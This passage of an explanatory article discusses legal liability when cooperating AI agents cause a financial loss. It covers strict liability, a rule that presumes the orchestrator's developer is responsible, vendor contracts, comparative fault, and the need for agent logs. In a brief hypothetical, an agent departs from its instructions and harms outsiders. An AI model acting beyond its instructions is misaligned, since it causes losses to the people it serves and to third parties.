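Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, also has drawbacks. IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, considers an agent that departs from its instructions and harms outsiders even though everyone involved had proper safeguards in place. Under a fault-based rule, the victims may not be able to show that anyone fell below the required standard. Strict liability would spare them a complicated dispute over shares of responsibility, but IMDA warns that it could make liability too broad and create moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay. If the invoice company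 always absorbed the loss, for example, the maker of the vendor agent would have less reason to improve it.

Srinivasan suggests several rules for agents from different companies. One is to presume that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This rule would be easy to apply to version A, but version B has no orchestrator, so the rule might encourage developers to build peer-to-peer systems to avoid it. A rule that assigned responsibility to whoever deployed the system would cover both versions.

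Assigning accountability in advance can be combined with finding fault afterwards, as in the Product Liability Directive. One company compensates the victim, then tries to recover money from the others. The victim doesn't have to wait for an investigation, but the companies still need one, and records good enough to show what each agent did.

### When the vendor agent belongs to an outside firm

Suppose the invoice company owns all the agents except the vendor agent, which it rents from a firm that checks suppliers. If the company was paying with a client's money, the client would normally claim the full $48,000 from the company under their contract. The company could not refuse merely because the firm's agent had made a mistake. It would have to compensate the client and then try to recover the money from the firm.

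If the money was its own, the company would claim first against the firm. The new European directive would not help, because the claimant is a company and has lost only money. The AI Act would probably not require logs either, even after 2027. Courts in most US states restrict negligence claims between businesses that have a contract when the loss is purely financial, with exceptions, including some for careless false statements. The contract would therefore probably decide most of the case, wherever the company was based.

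Much would depend on what the firm had promised. If the contract only required it to "check bank details", the firm could argue that its agent did so and judged the new account acceptable. If the contract required it to report any change of account, the vendor agent's report clearly did not meet that requirement.

The company's own agents could reduce what it recovers. A court or arbitrator might compare the two sides' fault and treat the agents' errors as their owners'. The earlier role-based shares suggest that the firm would then owe $24,000, or $8,000 in version A if the orchestrator should have asked what "acceptable" meant, although courts don't use Shapley values. In many US states, a negligence claimant who was mostly at fault recovers nothing.

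An orchestrator that can ask questions is a useful safeguard, but it also lets the outside firm blame someone else. The company could protect itself by having the orchestrator ask about any vague report and by recording the firm's answers.

The company also needs the firm's record of the lookup, because its own logs don't include it. The contract should give the company access to that record and require the firm to keep it for as long as either side could bring a claim. The contract may also cap what the firm has to pay. If the cap is one month's fees, the company will bear most of the loss even if the record proves that the firm's agent was at fault.
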